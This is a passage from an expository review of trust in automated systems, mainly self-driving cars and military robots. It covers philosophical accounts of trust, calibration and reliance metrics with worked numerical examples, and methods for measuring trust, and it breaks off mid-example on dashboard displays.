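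Nickel therefore defends a less demanding kind of trust in the automation itself. Unlike a bridge, which is only reliable or unreliable, an automated car also represents its surroundings correctly or incorrectly and draws good or bad inferences from them, so people can judge it by some of the standards they apply to one another. He does not think the car needs free will or moral capacities for this. A driver can then assess more than the car's record, for example whether it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, but these are still standards of competence and do not make the car capable of betraying her.

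### What soldiers need to know about each other

Military work gives a practical reason to want more than predictability. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, accept that one kind of trust suits artefacts, because it requires only a judgement that something is predictable or reliable. In the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call this thin trust. It means knowing what the other party will do, and it works only in familiar conditions. Thick trust means knowing why the other party acts, so a person can anticipate what they will do in conditions new to both.

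Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in one another because battlefields change quickly and no training can cover every situation. A soldier who knows what a comrade values and is trying to achieve can often guess what the comrade will do when the plan fails.

Roff and Danks consider weapons that would select and engage targets without a human operator, adapt to changes and make their own plans. Such a weapon might do something new even in familiar conditions, which undermines thin trust. Soldiers would also be unlikely to know why it acted, because it would lack human beliefs and desires, and this undermines thick trust. Greater autonomy could therefore reduce trust, at least in near-future systems. Roff and Danks suggest giving each weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with animals, and training it with the whole unit. They also suggest changing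 how armies develop and buy such systems so that everyone understands them.

Thick trust differs somewhat from what Baier meant by trust, since a soldier could know why an enemy acts and still expect only harm from him. Similarly, understanding why a machine acts as it does can make it easier to predict in new conditions without giving anyone reason to expect goodwill from it. *Principles into Practice*, a set of teaching materials on military ethics, blurs this difference when it calls transparency about a weapon's decisions crucial for "interpersonal trust".

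Drivers face a milder version of the soldiers' problem. Thin trust may be enough on a motorway the car has handled many times. But if a robotaxi stops at an unfamiliar accident scene, its remote supervisor also needs to know why, because the right response depends on whether the car detected an injured person or misread a reflection.

### Who has let the passenger down

If a Level 4 robotaxi misjudges a junction and injures its passenger, then on Ryan's view the car has disappointed her, but only people could have breached her trust. He worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who make and use it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody controls it well enough to deserve the blame. But Ryan finds it absurd that a manufacturer could escape responsibility for a Level 4 or 5 crash by pointing to the car's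 autonomy.

Ryan is right about that, but the conclusion does not depend on banning the word "trust". Someone who agrees with Nguyen can say that the car betrayed the passenger's unquestioning attitude and still hold the company responsible. The word "trustworthy" may lead people to blame companies less, but Ryan offers no experiment that tests this.

Responsibility is also different from betrayal. If the company knew that its cars misread such junctions and kept sending them out, it betrayed the passenger. If it tested the cars carefully and disclosed their limits, and nobody could have foreseen the fault, she may still deserve compensation, but it is harder to say that anyone betrayed her.

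The dispute also affects what "trustworthy" should mean when applied to a product, and so what laws that use the word can require. Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and reserve trustworthiness for organisations and the people in them. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) suggests a similar division. It uses a model from management research in which trust depends on competence and integrity, and proposes that integrity might matter for the engineers and companies but not for the system itself. A buyer would then need evidence about the car's performance and about the honesty of the firm that reported it.

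Calling the car "trustworthy" could still mean more than calling it "reliable". Nickel tentatively proposes two conditions for warranted trust in an automated system. First, the user must have grounds to expect that it will do the task adequately, such as her own experience, her peers' judgement or its designers' commitment to take her interests into account. Second, if she knew the reasons that influenced the system and thought them through, she would have to recognise them as good reasons in light of her own interests.

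A robotaxi might always arrive safely but take a longer route past a shop that pays the company for the traffic. It is reliable, so it meets the condition about performance, but it fails the condition about reasons because the passenger would reject the reason for the detour if she knew it. This is a fault in the car even if the car has no feelings or commitments, although the company is to blame.

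## When trust is well calibrated

Nickel's conditions concern whether someone has grounds to trust an automated system at all. An operator must also judge how much to trust it and where, because a self-driving car may drive well on one road and badly on another. Lee and See used the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well a person's trust matches what the system can do.

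Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. On a graph with trustworthiness along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the line, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, lies below it.

Resolution is how much trust changes when trustworthiness changes. A driver has poor resolution if she trusts only slightly more in a car that almost never leaves its lane than in one that drifts every few kilometres. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's changed relatively little.

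Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver with low functional specificity might stop trusting the car's lane keeping because its automatic parking scraped a wall. A driver with low temporal specificity might still trust the lane keeping when snow covers the painted lines, because it has worked well all year.

Researchers have used "calibration" to mean different things. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1987 model by Bonnie Muir and describes two papers from 1994. Bauhs and Cooke used "trust calibration" for the relation between users' reliance, which is a behaviour, and the system's reliability. Lee and Moray used it for the match between trust and the system's capability, and Lee and See kept that sense. The review found that researchers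 still had no single definition of appropriate trust.

### Why matching the average is not enough

Suppose a car drives itself along a motorway, and on each stretch its operator decides whether to watch it attentively. Nine stretches in ten are ordinary motorway, where the car needs no help on 99.9 per cent of stretches. The rest are roadworks, where it needs no help on 95 per cent. Overall, it needs no help on 99.41 per cent of stretches. A failure that nobody catches does 1,000 units of harm. Attentive monitoring catches every failure, but each stretch of it takes effort and lost time equivalent to 2 units of harm.

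| What the operator does | Monitoring cost per stretch | Expected cost of uncaught failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never monitors | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Always monitors | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Monitors only in roadworks | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Monitoring only in roadworks is cheapest because most failures happen there. In a thousand stretches of road, the car fails 5.9 times on average, and five of those failures happen in the hundred stretches with roadworks.

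The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that the car fails on a stretch, *C* the cost of an uncaught failure and *m* the cost of monitoring. Leaving the car alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C*, and monitoring costs *m*. The operator should therefore rely on the car without monitoring when

*p* × *C* < *m*

In the example, this condition holds when the failure probability is below 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2 per cent. Ordinary motorway driving, at 0.1 per cent, is below the threshold, and roadworks, at 5 per cent, are far above it.

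An operator whose trust exactly matches the car's average reliability expects it to fail on 0.59 per cent of stretches, whatever the road looks like. That is above the threshold, so she always monitors, and her average loss is 2.0 per stretch when it could be 1.1. Her trust is calibrated to the car as a whole but has no specificity.

Another operator might be badly calibrated and still monitor at the right times. If he thinks the car is ten times safer than it is, he puts the failure rate at 0.01 per cent on ordinary motorway and 0.5 per cent in roadworks, so he still monitors only in roadworks. If he thinks it is fifty times safer, his estimate for roadworks falls to 0.1 per cent, so he never monitors and his cost rises to 5.9. In this example, overtrust does harm only when it moves an estimate across the threshold.

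The threshold also depends on the stakes. If an uncaught failure caused a loss of 3,000, monitoring would be worthwhile even on ordinary motorway, where the expected loss would be 3 per stretch. Two operators with the same, correct level of trust in a car should therefore behave differently if one is carrying passengers and the other is returning it empty to the depot.

The example assumes that operators catch every failure while monitoring, but Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance gives little reason to think they do. If they catch only half, monitoring in roadworks alone costs 3.6 per stretch. That is still less than always monitoring (4.95) or never monitoring (5.9), but most of the cost now comes from failures that the operator missed while monitoring.

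A Level 2 driver must watch every stretch of road, so cannot choose among these policies. The example better fits a remote supervisor of several cars, who must neglect some to watch the others. The supervisor could use a warning before each set of roadworks, if the car can recognise them.

### What a clean record can show

The operators in the example knew the failure rates, but a real operator has to estimate them, often from a record with no failures.

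Suppose a car has the same probability *p* of failing on every trip, and the trips are independent. The probability of 500 trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)^500. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with such a record, statisticians commonly look for the *p* that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.006

A driver who has commuted both ways for a year without a failure can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent per trip. The usual shortcut, the "rule of three", is to divide three by the number of trips. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

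For the motorway operator, 0.6 per cent is too high, because her threshold is 0.2 per cent. She would need about 1,500 stretches without a failure before she could conclude from the record alone that the rate was below that threshold. Those stretches would all have to be of the same kind, because good experience on open motorway does not count towards roadworks. After 200 stretches, she will have met about 20 sets of roadworks. The car has a 36 per cent chance of getting through all 20 without help, even though it fails there fifty times as often as elsewhere.

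An attentive driver can learn faster than the rule of three suggests, because a car that brakes late or drifts towards the edge of its lane gives some warning before it fails outright. Manufacturers can also pool records. If ten thousand owners each made 500 trips without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 0.00006 per cent per trip. But this figure is also an average, so it would not help the operator decide when to watch unless the manufacturer broke it down by road and weather.

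Even a long record of trouble-free trips may not predict how a vehicle will perform after a software update. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) write that past results count as evidence about future ones only if the data represent the process they came from, that process doesn't change much over time, and the measure of success matches what the user is counting on. An update can change the process overnight, so the driver should restart the count of trouble-free trips unless the manufacturer can show that the update left the relevant functions alone.

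### Trust that is right by luck

Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is whether the person's trust would change if someone made the system better or worse at its task. Trust that matches a system's trustworthiness by luck, which philosophers call well-grounded but not justified, also fails this test.

They give the example of a user who trusts an AI model because it has a polished interface. A developer with a large budget may produce both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If the model got worse but the interface stayed the same, the user would trust the model as much as before. They also cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

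Jacovi and colleagues mention that researchers sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but it helps to keep the words separate because trust can be well calibrated without being warranted. Suppose two drivers have equally high trust in a car's lane keeping, and it is as good as they think. One trusts it because she has watched it on many kinds of road, the other because he likes the dashboard graphics. Both are well calibrated, but only her trust is warranted. If an update made the lane keeping worse, she might notice and trust it less, while he would have no reason to change his mind.

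The test is easy to pass, because it requires only that trust could in theory respond to a change in the system. If the failure rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent per trip, more than a third of drivers would still see no failure in their next 500 trips. A driver who judges the car by its record has warranted trust in this sense, but her trust may have very poor resolution.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, which they call a "contract", and that researchers should state what it is. They describe a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss. An explanation then shows that it is right more often on some kinds of case than on others. This does not make the model more accurate, but users can now trust it on the cases it handles well. For Jacovi and colleagues, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the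 patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes. Similarly, the motorway operator's car still manages 99.41 per cent of stretches, but knowing where it fails lowers her cost from 2.0 to 1.1.

Reliance can also be right by luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance, judged roughly by whether the AI turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, judged by whether relying on it was a sensible policy beforehand. An operator who looks away in roadworks has a bad strategy but gets a good outcome 95 per cent of the time. Looking away on ordinary motorway is the best policy available, yet it will lead to an uncaught failure about once in a thousand stretches. An investigator who sees only that failure may conclude that the operator trusted the car too much.

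### Putting numbers on appropriate reliance

Most measures of appropriate reliance come from experiments in which an AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. An obvious measure is how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object that this gives people credit for following advice that only confirmed what they already thought.

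They therefore ask each participant for an answer before showing the advice, and for a final answer afterwards. They leave out every case in which the advice agrees with the first answer, because nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The remaining cases give two ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

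Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person did not switch ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a remote supervisor looks at 100 camera images and decides whether the object in each is a real obstacle. She answers, sees the car's answer, and then gives her final one. She and the car agree on 60 images, which drop out. The other 40 divide like this:

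| First answers | She switches to the car's answer | She keeps her own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, the car is right | 15 (correct AI reliance) | 10 (under-reliance) | 25 |
| She is right, the car is wrong | 3 (over-reliance) | 12 (correct self-reliance) | 15 |

Her RAIR is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60, and her RSR is 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair the "appropriateness of reliance". A perfect score is 1 on both, but they do not expect anyone to reach it, because some of an AI's errors are random and people have no way to recognise them.

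For a yes-or-no verdict, they count reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone:

*P*(together) > max(*P*(person), *P*(AI))

Suppose the supervisor and the car were both right on 55 of the 60 images they agreed about, and she never changed her answer on those. Alone, she would have scored 70 and the car 80. Her final answers score 82, so she narrowly passes. If she had always adopted the car's answer, she would have scored 80, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

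Simpler measures can miss the difference between good and bad switching. One of them, the switch fraction, is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. It appears alongside RAIR and RSR in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). The supervisor's switch fraction is 18 out of 40, or 45 per cent. A colleague who switched 5 times when the car was right and 13 times when it was wrong would have the same switch fraction but end with only 62 correct answers.

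Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures in an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it. RAIR was 39 per cent with the highlighted words and 30 per cent without them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 69 per cent with them and 72 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants who saw only verdicts were right 55.5 per cent of the time before the advice and 53.9 per cent after it, so on average they failed the yes-or-no test. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, which makes the task much harder than supervising a car that rarely fails.

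An overall score for appropriate reliance can make people seem better at telling good advice from bad than they are. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent) than without them (40.0 per cent). The explanations made them somewhat more willing to follow advice in general, which raises the score when the advice is usually right.

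In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found several definitions and measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, so the results may not apply to experienced operators.

These measures also fit driving awkwardly, because they require a person to make a decision, receive advice and then reconsider, whereas the car is already steering. A researcher could instead count how often a driver intervened when necessary and how often she let the car drive when it wasn't. But without an initial decision from the driver, the count could not distinguish one who judged that the car was driving well from one who wasn't looking, whenever the car was in fact driving well.

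### Whether designers should aim at trust or behaviour

An operator's trust does harm only when it affects what the operator does, so designers might do better to target behaviour directly. Israelsen and Ahmed (2019) argue for this in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of "assurances", the features by which an artificial agent raises or lowers its user's trust. They point out that nobody can measure trust directly and that people rate it inconsistently, whereas a researcher can observe whether someone switched a system off. They rely on a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not reflect it.

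Other experiments support the warning. Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the groups with and without explanations gave almost identical trust ratings, 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, even though one group followed correct advice more often. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only moderate (r = 0.425), so their reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. Trust scales also have problems, which may explain some of the gap between what people report and what they do.

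Trust is still worth studying, because designers can shape behaviour directly only in situations they have foreseen. Lee and See were interested in trust because it guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. A driver trained to take over at roadworks signs knows what to do there, but at a flooded underpass she has to rely on what she thinks the car can handle.

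A driver's behaviour also does not show what caused it. The tired driver, for example, switched on a system he distrusted. If a driver fails to take over in roadworks, better information about the car's limits might correct a mistaken belief about what it can do, but it would not help if the cause was tiredness.

Israelsen and Ahmed still expect assurances to work by influencing trust, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. They want designers to judge the result by what people do, which is sensible where safety is the aim. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines calibration by whether people's judgements and their reliance both follow the system's actual capability in the conditions they encounter. A system could fail on either, and measuring both would show researchers which needed attention.

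### Decisions that calibration leaves out

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) doubt that calibrated trust is the right goal for many decisions people make with AI. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because that path is shorter, which is correct. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. The hiker trusted a tool that gave a correct answer, so a researcher who looked only at calibration would find nothing wrong. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

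Benk and Sokol base their diagnosis on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the possible situations and their consequences are known, and any missing probabilities could in principle be found. In a large-world problem, nobody can list everything that might happen. They argue that calibration applies to small-world problems, because it assumes that someone can establish whether the AI's output was correct, that the standard of correctness stays the same, and that everyone has agreed on what the decision is about. An AI tool may change the standard of correctness by changing what its user wants.

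Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better mathematical theory. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides such a theory. It compares people's decisions with a benchmark that optimally combines the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once the decision problem is settled. They are right, and the motorway example has the same limitation. It assumes two kinds of road, exact probabilities and a fixed penalty for failure, none of which a real operator has.

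Specificity is a better reply, but only a partial one. If the hiker had trusted the tool only about distance, he would have known that its advice did not settle which path was safer. Limiting trust in this way is part of calibration in Lee and See's full sense, which therefore covers more of the problem than Benk and Sokol allow. But calibration would not have prompted him to think about shelter, so their criticism stands on that point. They offer no experiment to show that tools designed around their approach lead to better decisions, and they acknowledge that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful, however carefully he had made it.

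Driving involves both kinds of problem. Whether a car will keep its lane for the next kilometre is close to a small-world question, because anyone can see afterwards whether it did. Deciding whether to set out in a storm is a larger problem, and so is deciding what a robotaxi should do when it has stopped at an accident. A remote supervisor may trust the car's map of the scene completely and still have to work out whether the car should drive past, wait or let its passenger out. Benk and Sokol claim only that researchers have applied calibration to such decisions without checking whether it fits, not that trust is irrelevant to them.

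They also observe that people can cope with uncertainty by adopting a rule in advance instead of delegating to an AI, which may be their most useful point for operators. An operator who follows the rule "Always watch in roadworks" does not need an accurate estimate of the car's failure rate, which she could hardly get from her own experience. The Level 2 driver's duty to watch every stretch is a broader rule of the same kind, and it protects people only if drivers can keep watching for a whole journey.

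## How trust is measured

Researchers have to measure an operator's trust before they can tell whether it is calibrated. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed sixteen kinds of self-report, nine measures of behaviour and four of physiology. They concluded that many of these methods measure something close to trust rather than trust itself. Questionnaires often record how trustworthy people think a system is, while behavioural measures record the risks people take with it, so two measures can disagree without either being faulty.

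### The most popular questionnaire

The most cited trust questionnaire is a twelve-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Earlier researchers had based their questions on theories of trust, some of which concerned romantic partners. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) instead started with what people mean by "trust".

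In the first of three studies, seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing, and judged whether each of 138 words was related to trust. The researchers dropped most of the words that the students found irrelevant or ambiguous, added some from the written descriptions, and kept 96. In the second study, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words for trust in people, some for trust in automated systems, and some for trust in general. In the third, participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers used these judgements to sort the words into twelve clusters, and based one statement on each cluster.

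People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings of the distrust statements, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all twelve.

A single score makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues thought it was, because words' average ratings for trust in automated systems and for distrust in them had a correlation of −0.95. But those ratings were about the meanings of words, and a driver who knows that "dependable" and "wary" have opposite implications for trust may still find her car dependable and be wary of it. If she answers 6 to all twelve items, her score is 4.3 with the distrust items reverse-scored. A driver with no opinion who answers 4 to everything scores 4.0, so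 the scale barely distinguishes the two drivers.

Scharowski and Perrig (2024) tested this scale in an online experiment with 1,485 people, who observed trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of an autonomous vehicle and a chatbot. The results suggested that trust and distrust are distinct and can exist together. Researchers who use the scale would therefore do better to report separate scores for trust and distrust.

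In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the survey's scale was skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The skew matters most when a researcher interprets a score by itself. For example, an average of 5 out of 7 can't show that drivers trust a car too much, because the high score may be partly due to the scale. Comparing two groups is safer if the skew affects both equally, though scores that are already high have less room to rise.

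The scale's development also met only 6 of 13 guidelines, according to expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires about human-robot interaction. Jian and colleagues reported no test of reliability or validity, and it was unclear whether they tried out the finished statements, since their participants had judged single words. One item is "I am familiar with the system". The students in the first study had rated familiarity as unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept the word because older questionnaires had used it. The weather forecasters who said they never trusted their equipment would presumably have given this item a high rating.

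### Scales for driving and for explainable AI

Newer questionnaires are more specialised. Holthausen and colleagues made the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, which measures trust in a particular driving situation. A driver who rates her car after each stretch of road can show that she trusts it on the open motorway but not in roadworks, which she could not show with a single overall rating.

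Körber's Trust in Automation scale is more general. It has 19 items in five groups: reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, the intention of the developers, and trust itself. Researchers can score the groups separately to see, for example, whether drivers think a car is competent but doubt its maker's motives. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), Körber reported tests of reliability and validity, but added two items after finishing the analysis.

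*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), by Hoffman and others, includes a trust scale for people who use an AI tool that explains itself. It has eight items, mostly adapted from earlier scales, and people answer each on a five-point range from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The items include whether the tool is predictable and whether it does better than a novice would. One item, from Jian and colleagues, is about being wary of the tool.

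This scale suits a tool that gives answers better than a car that acts. One item is about whether the tool works quickly, which is a poor sign of trust in a vehicle. Another includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A driver with well-calibrated trust should disagree, because no car is always correct, and her disagreement would lower her trust score. The scale can show whether trust has risen, but a designer who wants trust to be appropriate should not aim for the maximum score. Scharowski and Perrig also tested this scale, and their results supported its quality.

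Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, compared the most cited and best-validated questionnaires on trust in automation and robots. One of their tests was internal consistency, which is how well the answers to questions about the same thing agree with one another. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, alpha depends on the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between the answers, *r*:

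α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Razin and Feigh set a minimum alpha of 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. If the average correlation between questions is 0.3, a scale with four questions fails with an alpha of 0.63, while one with twelve passes with 0.84, even though its questions are no more closely related. A scale can also be consistent without measuring trust. Twelve questions about whether the dashboard is attractive would probably get consistent answers. Razin and Feigh nevertheless argue that the best questionnaires are converging on a common picture of how trust is structured. Their analysis covers only trust that people are conscious of and can report.

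Long questionnaires are also hard to repeat. Researchers usually have to interrupt the task to give them, so many wait until the end, when people may have forgotten how they felt at the difficult moments. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of mental workload in which repeatedly giving people a six-item questionnaire raised their workload by 18 per cent. A single question measured workload just as well, but nobody had thoroughly compared single questions with longer questionnaires for trust.

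Some researchers use very short measures to follow trust as it changes. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images over 40 trials with advice from an automated aid, and marked their trust on a line after each trial. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, also measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. People can also report whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since they last answered. This takes almost no time, but it shows only the direction of each change.

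### What drivers do

Behavioural measures of trust don't interrupt the driver, because a simulator can record every touch of the wheel or brake. But each action has more than one possible cause, so it may not reflect how much the driver trusts the system.

| What the driver does | What it may show about trust | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over without a request | Low trust | She enjoys driving |
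| Brakes while the car is steering | Low trust | She is worried about another driver |
| Often looks at the road | Low trust | She is following the rules for Level 2 |
| Reads or types | High trust | She has an urgent message |
| Responds slowly to a takeover request | High trust | She is tired, or the alarm is confusing |

Response times are especially hard to interpret. A driver who responds slowly to an alarm may have trusted the car too much to be prepared. But when people decide whether to accept a system's advice, researchers take a slow decision as a sign of distrust, because it suggests that the person is thinking the advice over. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on trust and response time as mixed.

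Counting takeovers may also miss small changes in trust. Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic control. If so, operators take over only when their distrust is strong enough to overcome their reluctance to switch.

Researchers mostly use eye movements to see whether people are checking the automation, though Kohn and colleagues class them as a physiological measure. They highly recommend eye tracking because it works in realistic settings and records changes within milliseconds. In a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues, people with more trust in the automation monitored it less. However, glances at the road are weaker evidence of distrust at Level 2, where watching the road is part of the driver's job. Some evidence also suggests that people check automation more when they have too little to do, so a driver who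 often looks up may be bored rather than distrustful.

Researchers can also lose information when they analyse behaviour. If a driver accepts four of a car's five suggestions, the researchers may record a "trust rate" of 0.8. That figure is the same whether she refused the first suggestion, before she knew the car, or the last, after it had made a mistake.

### Skin, heart and brain

Physiological measures could in principle track trust from moment to moment, without a questionnaire or waiting for the driver to act. To measure skin conductance, researchers attach electrodes, usually to the hand, to detect the extra sweat that comes with emotional arousal. Stress, pleasant excitement and mental effort all cause this sweating, so a driver's skin conductance might rise at a junction because she doubts the car or because a lorry has pulled out in front of it. Electrodes on the hands can also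 get in the way of steering.

Heart rate has a similar problem. Waytz and colleagues used it in 2014 as part of a combined measure of trust in a self-driving car. They expected people who trusted the car to show a smaller rise in heart rate during an accident. Variation in the time between heartbeats also reflects stress, but attempts to use it to measure trust in automation have had limited success.

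An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people monitor imperfect automation, an EEG can show signs of surprise or violated expectations. Surprise is closer to what trust researchers want to measure, because a driver who is surprised by an error had presumably expected the car to do better. But it does not show whether she was relying on the car at the time. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as the main measure of trust, and suggest keeping brain measures for research into how trust works.

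### What researchers do in practice

Most studies do not combine these methods. A 2019 systematic review covered 44 articles on trust between people and automation, 14 of them about cars. Thirty-three articles (75 per cent) used only subjective measures, and 18 (41 per cent) used measures that the researchers had devised themselves. Kohn and colleagues found something similar in an earlier review of their own, where 31 per cent of measures were custom scales, most with a single question. A custom scale may work well, but researchers cannot know this without testing it, and its results are difficult to compare with those of other studies.

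Even with a sound measure of trust, researchers can't tell whether trust is calibrated unless they compare it with what the system can do. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that tried to calibrate trust, and found 96 that made some form of this comparison. All 96 took place online or in a laboratory, and few recruited experts.

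The most common method was to give one group a more reliable system and another a less reliable one, then check whether the first group reported more trust. Suppose drivers of a car that handles 95 per cent of bends rate their trust in it at 5.8 out of 7 on average, and drivers of a car that handles 70 per cent rate theirs at 4.9. Their trust evidently varies with the car's reliability. But no rule specifies which rating suits a car that handles 70 per cent of bends, so the second group may still trust it far too much. In Lee and See's terms, the experiment has shown some resolution but not calibration.

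Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability, which also measures resolution. People whose trust changes sharply may be overreacting.

Eighteen of the papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images. They could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for both speed and accuracy. The researchers knew how reliable the aid was, so they could calculate the best number of images to delegate. For one such number, delegating 18 images would count as overtrust and delegating only 10 as undertrust. Comparing behaviour with an ideal is the most informative of the three methods because it sets a standard for how much trust is too much. But it measures reliance rather than trust, and Wischnewski and colleagues point out that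 a participant might delegate more just to save effort.

In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) objects that many researchers count an explanation as a success if it raises people's trust ratings. A good explanation of a poor system should lower them. Miller therefore wants researchers to vary how trustworthy the system is, and to give participants a task with something at stake and a real choice about whether to rely on the system.

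One design he recommends has two stages. Participants first get to know two systems, one of which performs better, with the help of an explanation. They then choose which system should do each of a series of tasks, without first seeing the systems' answers. If the explanation helps, they should choose the better system more often than people who did not receive it.

### Measuring soldiers' trust in armed robots

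The US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, including how people work with them. As part of this effort, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues studied 114 soldiers at six events, including a tabletop war game, mock battles and live firing, for *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). The soldiers used or discussed armed drones and four-legged robots. Researchers spent a month with some of the soldiers and recorded how they planned, fought and reviewed their simulated missions. These conditions are much closer to real use than those in the laboratory work Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed.

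Existing questionnaires seemed too general for combat, so the team wrote a new one with advice from experienced soldiers. Soldiers used it to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding shooting their own side. The team then analyzed the responses from three of the events using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions by how people answer them.

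It produced four groups of questions. Three made sense: whether the device works and follows the mission plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained questions that were favourable to trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The sample was also small, with 67 soldiers across the three events. One guideline the HRI Scale Database applies is ten people per question, which would allow only six questions.

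Equipment failures can also disrupt realistic trials. One live exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and in another the armed robot malfunctioned after only four of the six soldiers had finished a round of practice. The team was still analysing its recordings in 2025. The recordings may be more useful than the questionnaire if they show when soldiers hesitated or took back control.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

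Suppose a manufacturer tests two dashboard displays for a Level 2 car in a simulator, with 100 drivers using each. Display A shows only whether the car detects the lane markings. Display B also lists everything that might go wrong on the road ahead. At one point the car steers towards a barrier and the driver must take over. At another, it safely rounds a sharp bend. Afterwards, the drivers rate their trust.

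| Result | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Drivers who took over at the barrier | 88 | 71 |
| Drivers who took over at the harmless bend | 7 | 6 |

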